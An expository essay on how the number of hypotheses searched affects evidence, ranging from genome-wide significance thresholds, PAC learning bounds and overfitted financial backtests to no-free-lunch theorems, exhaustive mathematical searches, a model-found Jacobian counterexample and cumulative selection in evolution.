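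Geneticists still disagree about whether the threshold should be so strict. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, but a geneticist with hundreds of real variants to find may be willing to accept a few false ones. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual threshold with looser ones and with methods that limit the share of accepted variants that are false. Those methods are designed to control the positive predictive value directly.

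### A billion rules

A searcher can also use the union bound to work out how much data to collect. Suppose the chemist wants a rule that predicts from a molecule's structure whether it kills the bacterium. A computer lists a billion rules without regard to whether they are any good. The chemist then checks every rule against the same randomly chosen compounds, whose effects are known.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of all compounds. A bad rule has a chance of less than 1 − ε of being right about one random compound, so its chance of being right about *m* of them is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If there are |H| rules on the list, then by the union bound the chance that any bad rule gets a perfect score is less than:

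|H| × e^(−ε*m*)

The chemist wants this to be no more than a small number δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.01, checking a single rule takes about 460 compounds. Checking a billion rules takes about 2,530, and checking a billion billion takes about 4,610.

The number of compounds needed grows so slowly because each new compound eliminates, on average, at least 1% of the remaining bad rules. Sixty-nine compounds eliminate about half of them, whether ten remain or a billion. Doubling the length of the list therefore requires 69 more compounds, just as doubling the number of alternatives requires one more bit of evidence. The proof doesn't depend on where the rules came from, so a blind generator is as acceptable as an expert.

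Learning theorists call a rule that survives such a check *probably approximately correct*. It is only approximately correct because it may be wrong about up to 1% of compounds, and it may do much worse on kinds of compounds that the chemist didn't sample. The "probably" means that there is only a 1% chance that any bad rule gets a perfect score. The chance that a given survivor is bad can be much higher, because it also depends on how likely the list was to contain a good rule. If the chemist knows that the list contains a perfect rule, there is a 99% chance that no bad rule survives alongside it. If the chemist thinks there is only a 1% chance that the list contains a good rule, a survivor might have no better than even odds of being good.

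Real measurements also contain errors, so even the best rule will miss some compounds. The chemist then has to estimate each rule's error rate instead of looking for a perfect score. The corresponding formula is:

*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

Estimating the error rates of a billion rules to within one percentage point takes about 130,000 compounds. That is fifty times as many as before, but the sample size still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

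### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the list was complete before the chemist saw any results. A chemist who sees the results first can write a rule that merely repeats them, by naming the compounds that killed the bacterium and predicting that no others will. This rule gets a perfect score on those results but may be useless for any new compound.

Different results would have led the chemist to write a different rule, so it shouldn't be counted as only one. The results for *m* compounds could have come out in 2^*m* ways, so the chemist was choosing from 2^*m* rules. By the formula, choosing reliably from that many rules takes about 69 times as many compounds as the chemist has, whatever *m* is. The relevant number is therefore how many hypotheses the searcher could have ended up with, which may be far larger than the number tried.

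Reusing a test set causes the same problem more gradually. If the chemist keeps some compounds back for a final check, but adjusts the rule after seeing the score and checks again, the check becomes part of the search. When each check reveals only whether the new rule beats the old one, twenty checks can lead to about a million different rules, which is still manageable. Detailed scores can lead to far more. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) mentions two remedies. The reusable holdout keeps test data valid while an analyst returns to it repeatedly. The Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, limits what entrants learn by reporting improvements only in coarse steps.

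No one can correct for the number of trials if the searcher hides it. Bailey and colleagues imagine a researcher who tests strategies with a check that has a 5% false positive rate. After about twenty attempts, the researcher can expect a worthless strategy to pass. An investor who sees only that strategy cannot know about the other nineteen.

The simplest remedy is to settle on one hypothesis and then test it on data that played no part in the search. The number of earlier trials doesn't inflate the result of that test. The stock-tip client can do this by waiting for more forecasts. After the tenth month, the adviser has only one client left and can no longer cover both outcomes. Ten more correct forecasts would supply another ten bits of evidence and raise the chance that the adviser has real ability from 0.1% to about 50%.

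But the test data have to be new to the researcher. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers who hold back part of a historical record have usually had access to all of it. They also object that a hold-out test doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher has tried on it. They praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, using prices that did not yet exist.

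### Overfitted backtests

Much of the evidence about what happens without such precautions comes from finance. A *backtest* simulates how an investment strategy would have performed in the past. Analysts often summarise it with the Sharpe ratio, which is the annualised ratio of the average return above that of a safe investment to the standard deviation of the returns. With one year of data, the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies have a standard deviation of about one, so the table above applies directly. An analyst who tries ten worthless strategies can expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57.

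More years of data reduce the effect of luck, so with *y* years the analyst divides the expected best score by √*y*. By this calculation, an analyst can try only seven independent, worthless strategies on two years of data, or 45 on five years, before the best of them is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem on about four years of daily prices that they had generated at random, so there was no real pattern to find. They tried 8,800 trading rules, which combined different days of the month to enter the market, holding periods, limits on losses and directions of bet. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard calculation gave less than a 1% chance that its true value was below zero. A ratio of 1.27 over four years is about what one would expect from the best of 100 independent rules, not 8,800, probably because many of the rules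 were nearly identical.

In another of their simulations, the strategies that did best in the first half of a random series had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.7 in that half and about zero in the second. The authors also warn that a good backtest can predict losses. They proved this for series that tend to return to a long-run level, where an unusually good first half leaves such a series further to fall, but it isn't true of investments in general.

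Real strategies perform worse once people invest in them. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) studied 1,726 strategies that banks and asset managers had sold to institutions. The average risk-adjusted return was 4.1% in the year before launch, when only the backtest existed, and 1.0% in the year after. Liu attributes most of the fall to market conditions before launch, which had favoured all strategies of the same type, so the fall doesn't measure overfitting alone. Liu also cites a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues, in which the returns of published strategies fell by about 43% after publication, mostly because of overfitting.

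Gençay tested whether a search could correct for the number of strategies tried while it was still running. Language models proposed and revised trading strategies, about a hundred per search. To count as a discovery, a strategy had to beat the score expected from luck alone, given the number of strategies tried so far and the spread of their scores. Of the 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended without a discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On later data, neither kind of search produced returns clearly different from zero, so the rule made the reported results more reliable but didn't lead to better strategies.

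The experiment also showed that trials are hard to count, since its 100 strategies amounted to only six to eight independent ones. Gençay also proved that adding mediocre candidates to a search can lower the bar. They increase the count, which raises the bar slightly, but they narrow the spread of scores, which lowers it by more. After 100 strategies, adding one more with an exactly average score lowers the bar by about 0.4%. Gençay suggests either setting a minimum for the spread or never lowering the bar.

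Economists have also tried to correct for searches made by many people over decades. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes White's Reality Check, a method from 2000 that tests whether the best strategy beats a benchmark after accounting for every strategy examined. The method requires a list of those strategies. Harvey, Liu and Zhu, in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argue that after hundreds of attempts to explain stock returns, a new factor should lie more than three standard errors from zero instead of the usual two. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* replies that unpublished failures make it very hard to estimate the share of factors that are false, and therefore to know whether the threshold should rise at all. More recently, Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao, in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, proposed a way to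 calculate a minimum threshold without assuming how many tests people ran.

Bailey and colleagues suspect that a large proportion of published backtests are misleading, though the estimates that most published predictors of stock returns are true suggest otherwise. Their mathematics shows how easily backtests could mislead, but it can't show how often they have.

### Predictions and accommodations

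The advice to use fresh data seems to imply that evidence counts for more if somebody stated the hypothesis first. Philosophers call this view *predictivism*. They contrast predicting a result with accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a result that is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought that predictions seem special because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it. In his view, stating a hypothesis first adds nothing if it is "merely a guess".

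Patrick Maher used a coin example to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 flips, writes down the apparently random results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. Maher explained that the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so a reliable method is a better explanation than luck, even if such methods are extremely rare.

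This works only if nobody chose the second person for being right. If people had written down every possible sequence, one of them would have been right about all 99 flips but, like the stock adviser, would know nothing about the next one.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin alternates between tails and heads. The person who watched the flips then seems just as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concludes that what matters is whether something connects the results. A successful prediction is a sign of such a connection when the pattern isn't visible.

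Roger White compares a theorist to an archer who aims at the truth. A theory's fit with data is evidence of good aim unless the theorist designed the theory to fit that data, in which case the design explains the fit. White thinks predictions keep this advantage over designed fits even among fully informed scientists, because scientists can't be certain how reliable their own methods are.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connect the question to overfitting. Because measurements contain errors, a curve that passes through every point has usually also fitted the errors. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data first. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. But if we can examine both theories, we can check for overfitting directly. One method, due to Hirotugu Akaike, takes the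 logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a theory and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Once we have both scores, it no longer matters that Annie saw all the data before building her theory.

Some philosophers have gone further than any of these and held that data never support a theory built to fit them. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and then estimates the share of black tickets in the urn from the share in the draws. The draws support the estimate very well, although the estimate came from them. Deborah Mayo makes a similar point about the average test score of a class. She asks whether a hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false, and an average calculated from everyone's scores certainly would have. In a 1959 paper, Kish describes a study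 that fails this standard. The study compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, so some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, find considerable disagreement about the value of prediction, much of it over whether it matters in itself that a theory came before the data, or only as a sign of something else. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that Maher has found any scientifically significant way in which the order itself matters. Few dispute the weaker view that a successful prediction is often a sign of some other virtue, and White calls it uncontroversial. Finnur Dellsén gives a reason to prefer theories that came after the data, suggesting that such data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated.

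The worn lock, with its eleven working codes, shows when the order should matter. If the thief finds a working code by throwing dice, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being the owner's, whether it came up on the first throw or the thousandth. Writing the code down before testing it doesn't change that chance, so Keynes was right about blind guesses.

Now suppose a stranger opens the lock on the first try. Someone who was guessing would do this about once in 900 attempts. If one stranger in a hundred knows the owner's code, there is a 90% chance that this one does, and a 91% chance that the code is the right one. A successful prediction is valuable because it is evidence about the person who made it. If we already know that the candidate came from dice, its success teaches us nothing more about its source.

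### Einstein's confidence

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test Einstein's general theory of relativity by observing a solar eclipse. According to a well-known but possibly inaccurate story, someone asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with the theory. He answered that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that this answer was more reasonable than it sounds.

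Yudkowsky argues that the more theories are possible, the more evidence it takes to find the right one. If there are 100 million, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make the right one more likely than not, and only about seven more to make it 99% certain. A test with a false positive rate of one in a million would still leave about a hundred wrong theories. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to single out the right theory as worth considering. If Einstein had enough evidence to do that, he probably had nearly enough to be confident, and perhaps more than enough.

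The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong. Einstein may have been one of many overconfident people, and the one who happened to be right. Another reader pointed out that 27 coin flips are also enough to pick one of the 100 million theories, but they provide no evidence that it is true. The 27 bits of information needed to single out a theory are evidence only if the process that supplied them depended on how the world is.

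Yudkowsky answered Hanson that Einstein had already been "lucky" once before. When a different reader objected that people often propose complex theories that turn out to be wrong, Yudkowsky replied that they don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even people who propose ten wrong theories for every right one can't be guessing blindly. This is a good answer to the suggestion of pure luck, because a group that picks from 100 million alternatives and is right once in eleven attempts has supplied about 23 of the 27 bits needed to identify the right one before anyone runs an experiment. But odds of ten to one against are still a poor basis for certainty, so Einstein needed further grounds, such as his earlier success with special relativity or the small number of equations that met his requirements. The ten-to-one ratio is also only a supposition, and Barnes (2022),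 in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites Magnus and Callender on the lack of information about how often the theories people propose are true.

Elegance alone had misled physicists before. In 1867 William Thomson proposed that atoms were vortices in the ether, and many British physicists worked on the idea for two decades before losing confidence in it. As late as 1903, Albert Michelson wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not". Someone who had found the equations of general relativity by rolling dice would have had a better theory than Thomson's, but no reason yet to believe it. They would have needed all 27 bits from later tests.

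## How large a space can be searched blindly?

How hard a space is to search blindly depends less on its size than on how common the good candidates are. Someone picking at random, with repeats allowed, from 100 million possible theories of gravity would need about 100 million attempts on average if only one theory was right, but about twenty if five million were right.

### The waiting time

Suppose a share *p* of the candidates is good and the searcher draws at random. One draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one good candidate is therefore:

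1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Sixty random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of candidates, whether the space holds a thousand candidates or a billion billion. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) credits the formula behind this result to Hamlet and uses it to set a baseline for cleverer methods. If 1 in 17 candidates is statistically indistinguishable from the best, about 49 random draws give a 95% chance of including one.

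| Share of candidates that are good | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

If a fraction *p* of the candidates are good, finding one takes 1/*p* random draws on average, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/*p*. Avoiding repeats helps little unless the search covers much of the space. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the average number of draws without repeats as (*N* + 1)/(*g* + 1), where *N* is the number of candidates and *g* the number of good ones. For the worn lock with eleven working codes, that is 833 tries, compared with 909 when codes can repeat.

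A search that discards half of the remaining candidates at each step is much faster. *SNEAK* (2021), which describes a tool for software engineers, calculates that repeated halving can reach the top 1% with about 16 samples in the best case, compared with 299 for random draws. But halving requires a test that shows which half to keep, and a failed attempt to open a lock doesn't show that.

The best 5% may also not be good enough. If a working lock has 10,000 possible codes, the best 5% are 500 codes, and at least 499 of those don't open it.

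The formula also assumes that the searcher recognises a good candidate. If the test is imperfect, bad candidates that pass it accumulate as the search continues. If only one compound in a million worked, the chemist would test 1.25 million on average to find one that works and passes, and about 62,500 useless ones would pass first.

### Long targets

When only one candidate is right, the average search time grows with the size of the space. A target of *L* symbols from an alphabet of *K* is one of *K*^*L* possible strings, so random typing takes *K*^*L* attempts on average. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) retells Richard Dawkins's example of a monkey that has to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 keys, 26 for letters and one for the space bar, this takes about 10^40 attempts.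 At a billion attempts a second, the monkey would need 27 trillion times the age of the universe.

Faster typing hardly helps. In the same time, a monkey that typed a million times faster could find a line only four characters longer. (Keeping each correct letter would reduce the task to a few hundred keystrokes, which is the idea behind cumulative selection.)

Waiting times can grow just as fast when each requirement is easy to meet by chance, because a candidate must meet all of them at once. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, and half of the available designs for each part would work. If the choices are independent, only about one machine in a million has 20 working parts. With 100 parts, it is about one in 10^30.

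### Random draws and regular grids

Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that when only a few trials are possible, spacing them evenly is often a mistake. They studied the settings that researchers choose before training a neural network, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Researchers usually picked a few values for each setting and tried every combination.

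Suppose only one of two settings affects the result. A nine-trial grid, with three values of each setting, tests only three values of the one that matters, while nine random trials test nine. If the good values cover a tenth of that setting's range, the grid has about one chance in three of hitting them, while the random trials have a 61% chance. Adding more irrelevant settings makes the grid much larger without improving its chances. With ten settings at three values each, the grid needs 59,049 trials and still tests only three values of the important one.

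Bergstra and Bengio compared random trials with grids that other researchers had used in 2007 on eight image-classification tasks. The grids averaged 100 trials, and eight random trials matched or beat them. On each task, only one to four of the seven settings mattered much. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied by task, so no single grid could have been efficient for all eight. On the easiest task, four or eight trials often did as well as many more, so Bergstra and Bengio inferred that between an eighth and a quarter of the search space was about as good as the best settings.

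They then added settings for preparing the data, many of which made the results worse. Random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more, it found better results than it had in the smaller space. Enlarging the space made good candidates rarer but also added some better ones.

Random search's advantage over grids did not depend on randomness. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulation with hidden targets that filled 1% of a space, the Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points that are evenly spread but not in rows, found the target a few percentage points more often than random draws did. Some grids were best at finding cube-shaped targets, but every grid did worse than the other methods on long, thin ones, where some settings hardly matter. Random draws have the same chance of hitting a target of a given volume whatever its shape.

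### No free lunch

Random search can beat an orderly method, but no method is best for all problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They showed that any two search methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. This holds for any performance measure based on the scores the methods find.

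The proof treats every assignment of scores to candidates as equally likely. Under that assumption, the scores a searcher has already seen don't help predict the rest, because for every assignment in which the next candidate scores well, there is another with the same scores so far in which it scores badly. A method that moves towards higher scores therefore finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than a method that moves towards lower scores.

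Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, which applies to any collection of equally likely problems. All methods perform equally if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the collection. The thief's lock meets this condition if every code is equally likely, so counting up from 0000 is as good as any other order. If owners often choose birth years, some codes are more likely than others and the order matters.

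Few collections of problems meet the condition. With four candidates and two possible scores, only 31 of the 65,535 possible collections do. This count is weak evidence about real problems, which are not a random sample of all possible ones. A stronger reason to doubt that real problems meet the condition is that similar candidates usually have similar scores. For example, changing a recipe slightly rarely turns the best cake into the worst. Shuffling the scores can put the best cake next to the worst, so a collection of problems without such jumps fails the condition.

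The theorem therefore doesn't imply that random search works as well as guided search on real problems. Marcus Hutter has called the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) reports his reason, which is that people rarely want to find the highest point of "white noise functions".

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorem gives no reason to think all problems are equally likely, and calls that assumption a tool for proving other results. But he adds that rejecting it doesn't show which method to use. A method does well when it suits the problems, so anyone recommending one needs a reason to think it does. Hutter is right about practice, but the success of any method still depends, as Wolpert says, on a fact about the world that the method can't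 supply.

Wolpert extends the argument to science with a related theorem about learning from data. It implies that a scientist who always chose the theory that did *worst* on fresh data would predict unseen cases as well as anyone else, averaged over all possible worlds. Scientists sensibly prefer the theory that did best, but Wolpert argues that this preference assumes something about the actual world, and that nobody has managed to state the assumption precisely.

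### Monkeys that type programs

That assumption could be that the world is fairly simple. A blind generator can favour simple candidates without any information about which are true. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a monkey that types computer programs instead of text. Suppose the target is "01" repeated 500 times. A monkey typing text on a keyboard with *M* keys has one chance in *M*^1000 of producing it. A monkey typing programs could produce the same output with "print '01' 500 times;", which has only 21 characters, so its chance is at least one in *M*^21. On a 50-key keyboard, that is about one in 10^36, compared with one in 10^1699 for typing the text directly.

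*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes a computer that takes coin flips as its program. If the shortest program that produces an output is *k* bits long, the computer produces that output with probability 2^−*k*, up to a constant factor, so each extra bit roughly halves the probability. This length *k* is the output's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

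This doesn't help with most outputs, because no program much shorter than the output can produce them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula which implies that at most about one random bit string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. It probably doesn't help with the weasel line either, since a program to print that line would have to contain most of it.

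In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search method that uses the same weighting by length for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of *k* bits about 2^−*k* of the total running time, and checks every answer a program prints. If some program of *k* bits would find a correct answer and check it in *t* steps, Levin's search will succeed within about 2^*k* × *t* steps.

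The factor 2^*k* doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In that sense, Levin's search is nearly as good as the best program, even if nobody knows what that program is. But the factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one, so the method is rarely practical.

Levin's search is undirected because it favours short programs whether or not they work. This saves time only if the problems tend to have short solutions. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems tend to be simple. They used neural networks to compress the labels in real data sets, such as the categories of images, far more than anyone could compress random labels.

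Simplicity may not help a searcher much, however. Everitt and colleagues proved that if simpler problems are more likely, some methods do better than random search at finding the highest score, but that under weak assumptions, no method a computer can run does much better. The thief's lock suggests why. "Every code fails except 7294" is a very simple pattern, but the codes that fail give no clue to the one that works.

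### Searching everything

In mathematics, a test can have a false positive rate of zero, so even an enormous search produces no false positives. Sometimes the search can also cover the whole space. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. They found a colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none works up to 7,825.

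The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them one at a time. But a single contradiction can eliminate many colourings at once. Since 3² + 4² = 5², every colouring in which 3, 4 and 5 match is wrong, which rules out a quarter of all colourings. The program first simplified the problem, then split it into a million cases by fixing the colours of selected numbers. It split these again into billions of smaller cases and showed that every one led to a contradiction. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. The program used rules of thumb to choose which numbers to colour first, so the order was not blind, but the proof still accounts for every colouring.

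*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a completed search through Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. Some of these machines stop and others run forever. The fifth busy beaver number is the most steps that any machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

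There are nearly 17 trillion such machines. The researchers reduced these to 181,385,789 cases by filling in each machine's rules only when the machine first needed them. They then had to prove that every machine either stops by step 47,176,870 or never stops. No single method can decide whether any given Turing machine stops, so they wrote several programs that each handled a large family. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have discovered its behavior just by running it.

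*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) covered a space of 22,028,942 possible theorems. Each was a claim that one of 4,694 algebraic laws implies another. One such law is the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, where ◇ stands for any operation that combines two things into one. About 37% of the claims were true.

A table of the nine possible results in rock, paper, scissors is enough to prove that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winner when *x* plays *y*, or *x* itself when they are the same. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock, so the associative law fails.

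A computer can find such tables by brute force only when they are small. There are 19,683 possible tables for three objects and about 3 × 10^17 for five. The project also used algebraic formulas and other constructions to find counterexamples. About two dozen false implications needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. Only 10,657 of the eight million true implications needed a direct proof, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

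### Proving that something does not exist

Good candidates may still exist after a random search fails. If *n* random draws all fail, the searcher can be 95% confident only that the share of good candidates is below about 3/*n*. For example, if a thief uses dice to pick 10,000 four-digit codes at random, with repeats allowed, and none opens the lock, the thief can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of codes work. One of the 10,000 possible codes could still be correct, since that is only 0.01% of them. If the thief instead tried every code with a reliable test and all failed, no four-digit code would work.

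An exhaustive search can prove that no good candidate exists only if its list is complete and its test has 100% power, meaning that it never rejects a good candidate. If a combination lock sticks, a thief trying every code may dial the right one without noticing. Proving that a good candidate exists requires only one genuine example, so false positives are the only danger. The difference is large in the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. A computer can check a valid colouring for n = 7,824 in a second, while the proof that none exists for n = 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

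No person can read a proof of that size, so mathematicians rely on programs to check it. When Brady settled the fourth busy beaver number in 1983, he read long printouts of the last few machines and satisfied himself that none would ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues have since confirmed his answer in Coq, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). Coq also checked their result for five states, including the claim that they had left no machine out.

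Some finite spaces can't be searched exhaustively, even in principle. One Turing machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is false, so determining the busy beaver number for 25 states would settle the conjecture. For 636 states, the usual axioms of set theory can't determine the number, provided that they are consistent. The list of machines is finite, but no test based on those axioms can decide for every machine whether it stops.

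A search can also cover a space that doesn't contain the answer. At least 820 of the false implications in the Equational Theories Project have only infinite counterexamples, so no search of finite tables, however long, would find one. In one further case, neither people nor computers could determine whether a finite counterexample exists. Bolan and colleagues suspect that one does, and a long search without success can't rule it out.

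### The Jacobian counterexample

Some candidates are easy to check but almost impossible to find by trying everything. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

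In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls a very casual post on X. He had found it with the company's language model Claude Fable. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

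2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" but thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. The map's highest-degree polynomial has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients. The determinant for three such polynomials could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. Even if the coefficients were limited to whole numbers from −12 to 12, as they are in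 this example, there would be about 10^503 maps to try.

The counterexample seems less surprising once one knows which kind of map to search. Tao explains it by starting from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Most cubics are products of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same result. After some adjustments, this becomes a map that can be undone locally but not globally. The explanation also requires the starting points to form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies this with algebra but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. Counterexamples are far more common among maps built in this way than among all polynomials of degree seven. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after the model found the map, so it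 doesn't show how the model found it.

Several systems of 2025 and 2026 combine a language model that proposes candidates with a program that checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that score best on automatic tests. For the Jacobian map, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a check of the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others have checked it with a similar program called Lean. The proposals in such systems are not blind, because a model trained on human mathematics and code is more likely to produce candidates that resemble ones that worked before. AlphaEvolve also builds on its own earlier successes. Good candidates are therefore more common among the proposals, and the search takes less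 time. A formula that passes an exact check is equally reliable whether it was proposed by a language model or generated at random.

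## How does evolution find what random sampling could not?

A four-digit lock stays shut whether a thief has three digits right or none. Suppose each wheel catches slightly when it reaches its correct digit. The thief can now set the wheels one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and open the lock within 40 tries, or two minutes. The thief still starts out knowing nothing about the code. The search is faster only because the thief can detect each correct digit separately and keep it while finding the others.

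Evolution by natural selection is the standard example of *cumulative selection*, in which variation and testing repeat and each round starts from what earlier rounds kept.

### One letter at a time

Dawkins explained the idea with his line from *Hamlet*. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) uses a version without spaces, METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, as the combination for a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z. The wheels spin to random letters once a second. If the whole phrase must come up in a single spin, the average wait is about 10^25 years, nearly a quadrillion times the age of the universe. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the average wait is about ten minutes or less.

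Arthur gives formulas for three kinds of search. With *K* letters in the alphabet, a phrase of length *L*, and γ equal to about 0.577, they are:

| Search | Average number of spins | Time for the 23-letter phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random (all letters right at once) | *K*^*L* | 10^25 years |
| Ordered (letters come right in a fixed order) | *KL* − (*L* − 1) | 9.6 minutes |
| Unordered (letters come right in any order) | about *K*(ln *L* + γ) | 1.6 minutes |

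In the ordered search, only one wheel matters at a time. Each takes 26 spins on average, so all 23 take nearly 600. In the unordered search, any wheel can stop at any time. About half the letters are right after 18 seconds and 22 of the 23 after 80 seconds, and the rest of the time is spent on the last one.

The ordered search represents cases where some intermediate stages wouldn't survive. Arthur compares it to a word ladder, a puzzle in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word. HEAD can become TAIL by way of HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. Allowing non-words such as TEAD and TAID would open more routes, but in biology these correspond to offspring that die. Most real cases should fall between the two formulas, provided that a path exists.

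A larger population barely helps a random search. Even with a billion locks, each spun a billion times, the search would find a phrase of only about twelve letters.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, apply the unordered search to a whole genome. They imagine 20,000 genes that each need replacing with a better version, and give each gene a 1 in 40 chance of improving in any round. Getting all 20,000 right in one round would take about 10^32,000 rounds. If the improved genes stay improved, it takes about 390. The number still to improve after *r* rounds is, on average:

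20,000 × (39/40)^*r*

This falls to about one when *r* is 390. The last few genes take slightly longer, and the fuller formula gives 414. The number of genes that remain halves every 27 rounds, so a genome with twice as many genes would need only 27 more rounds.

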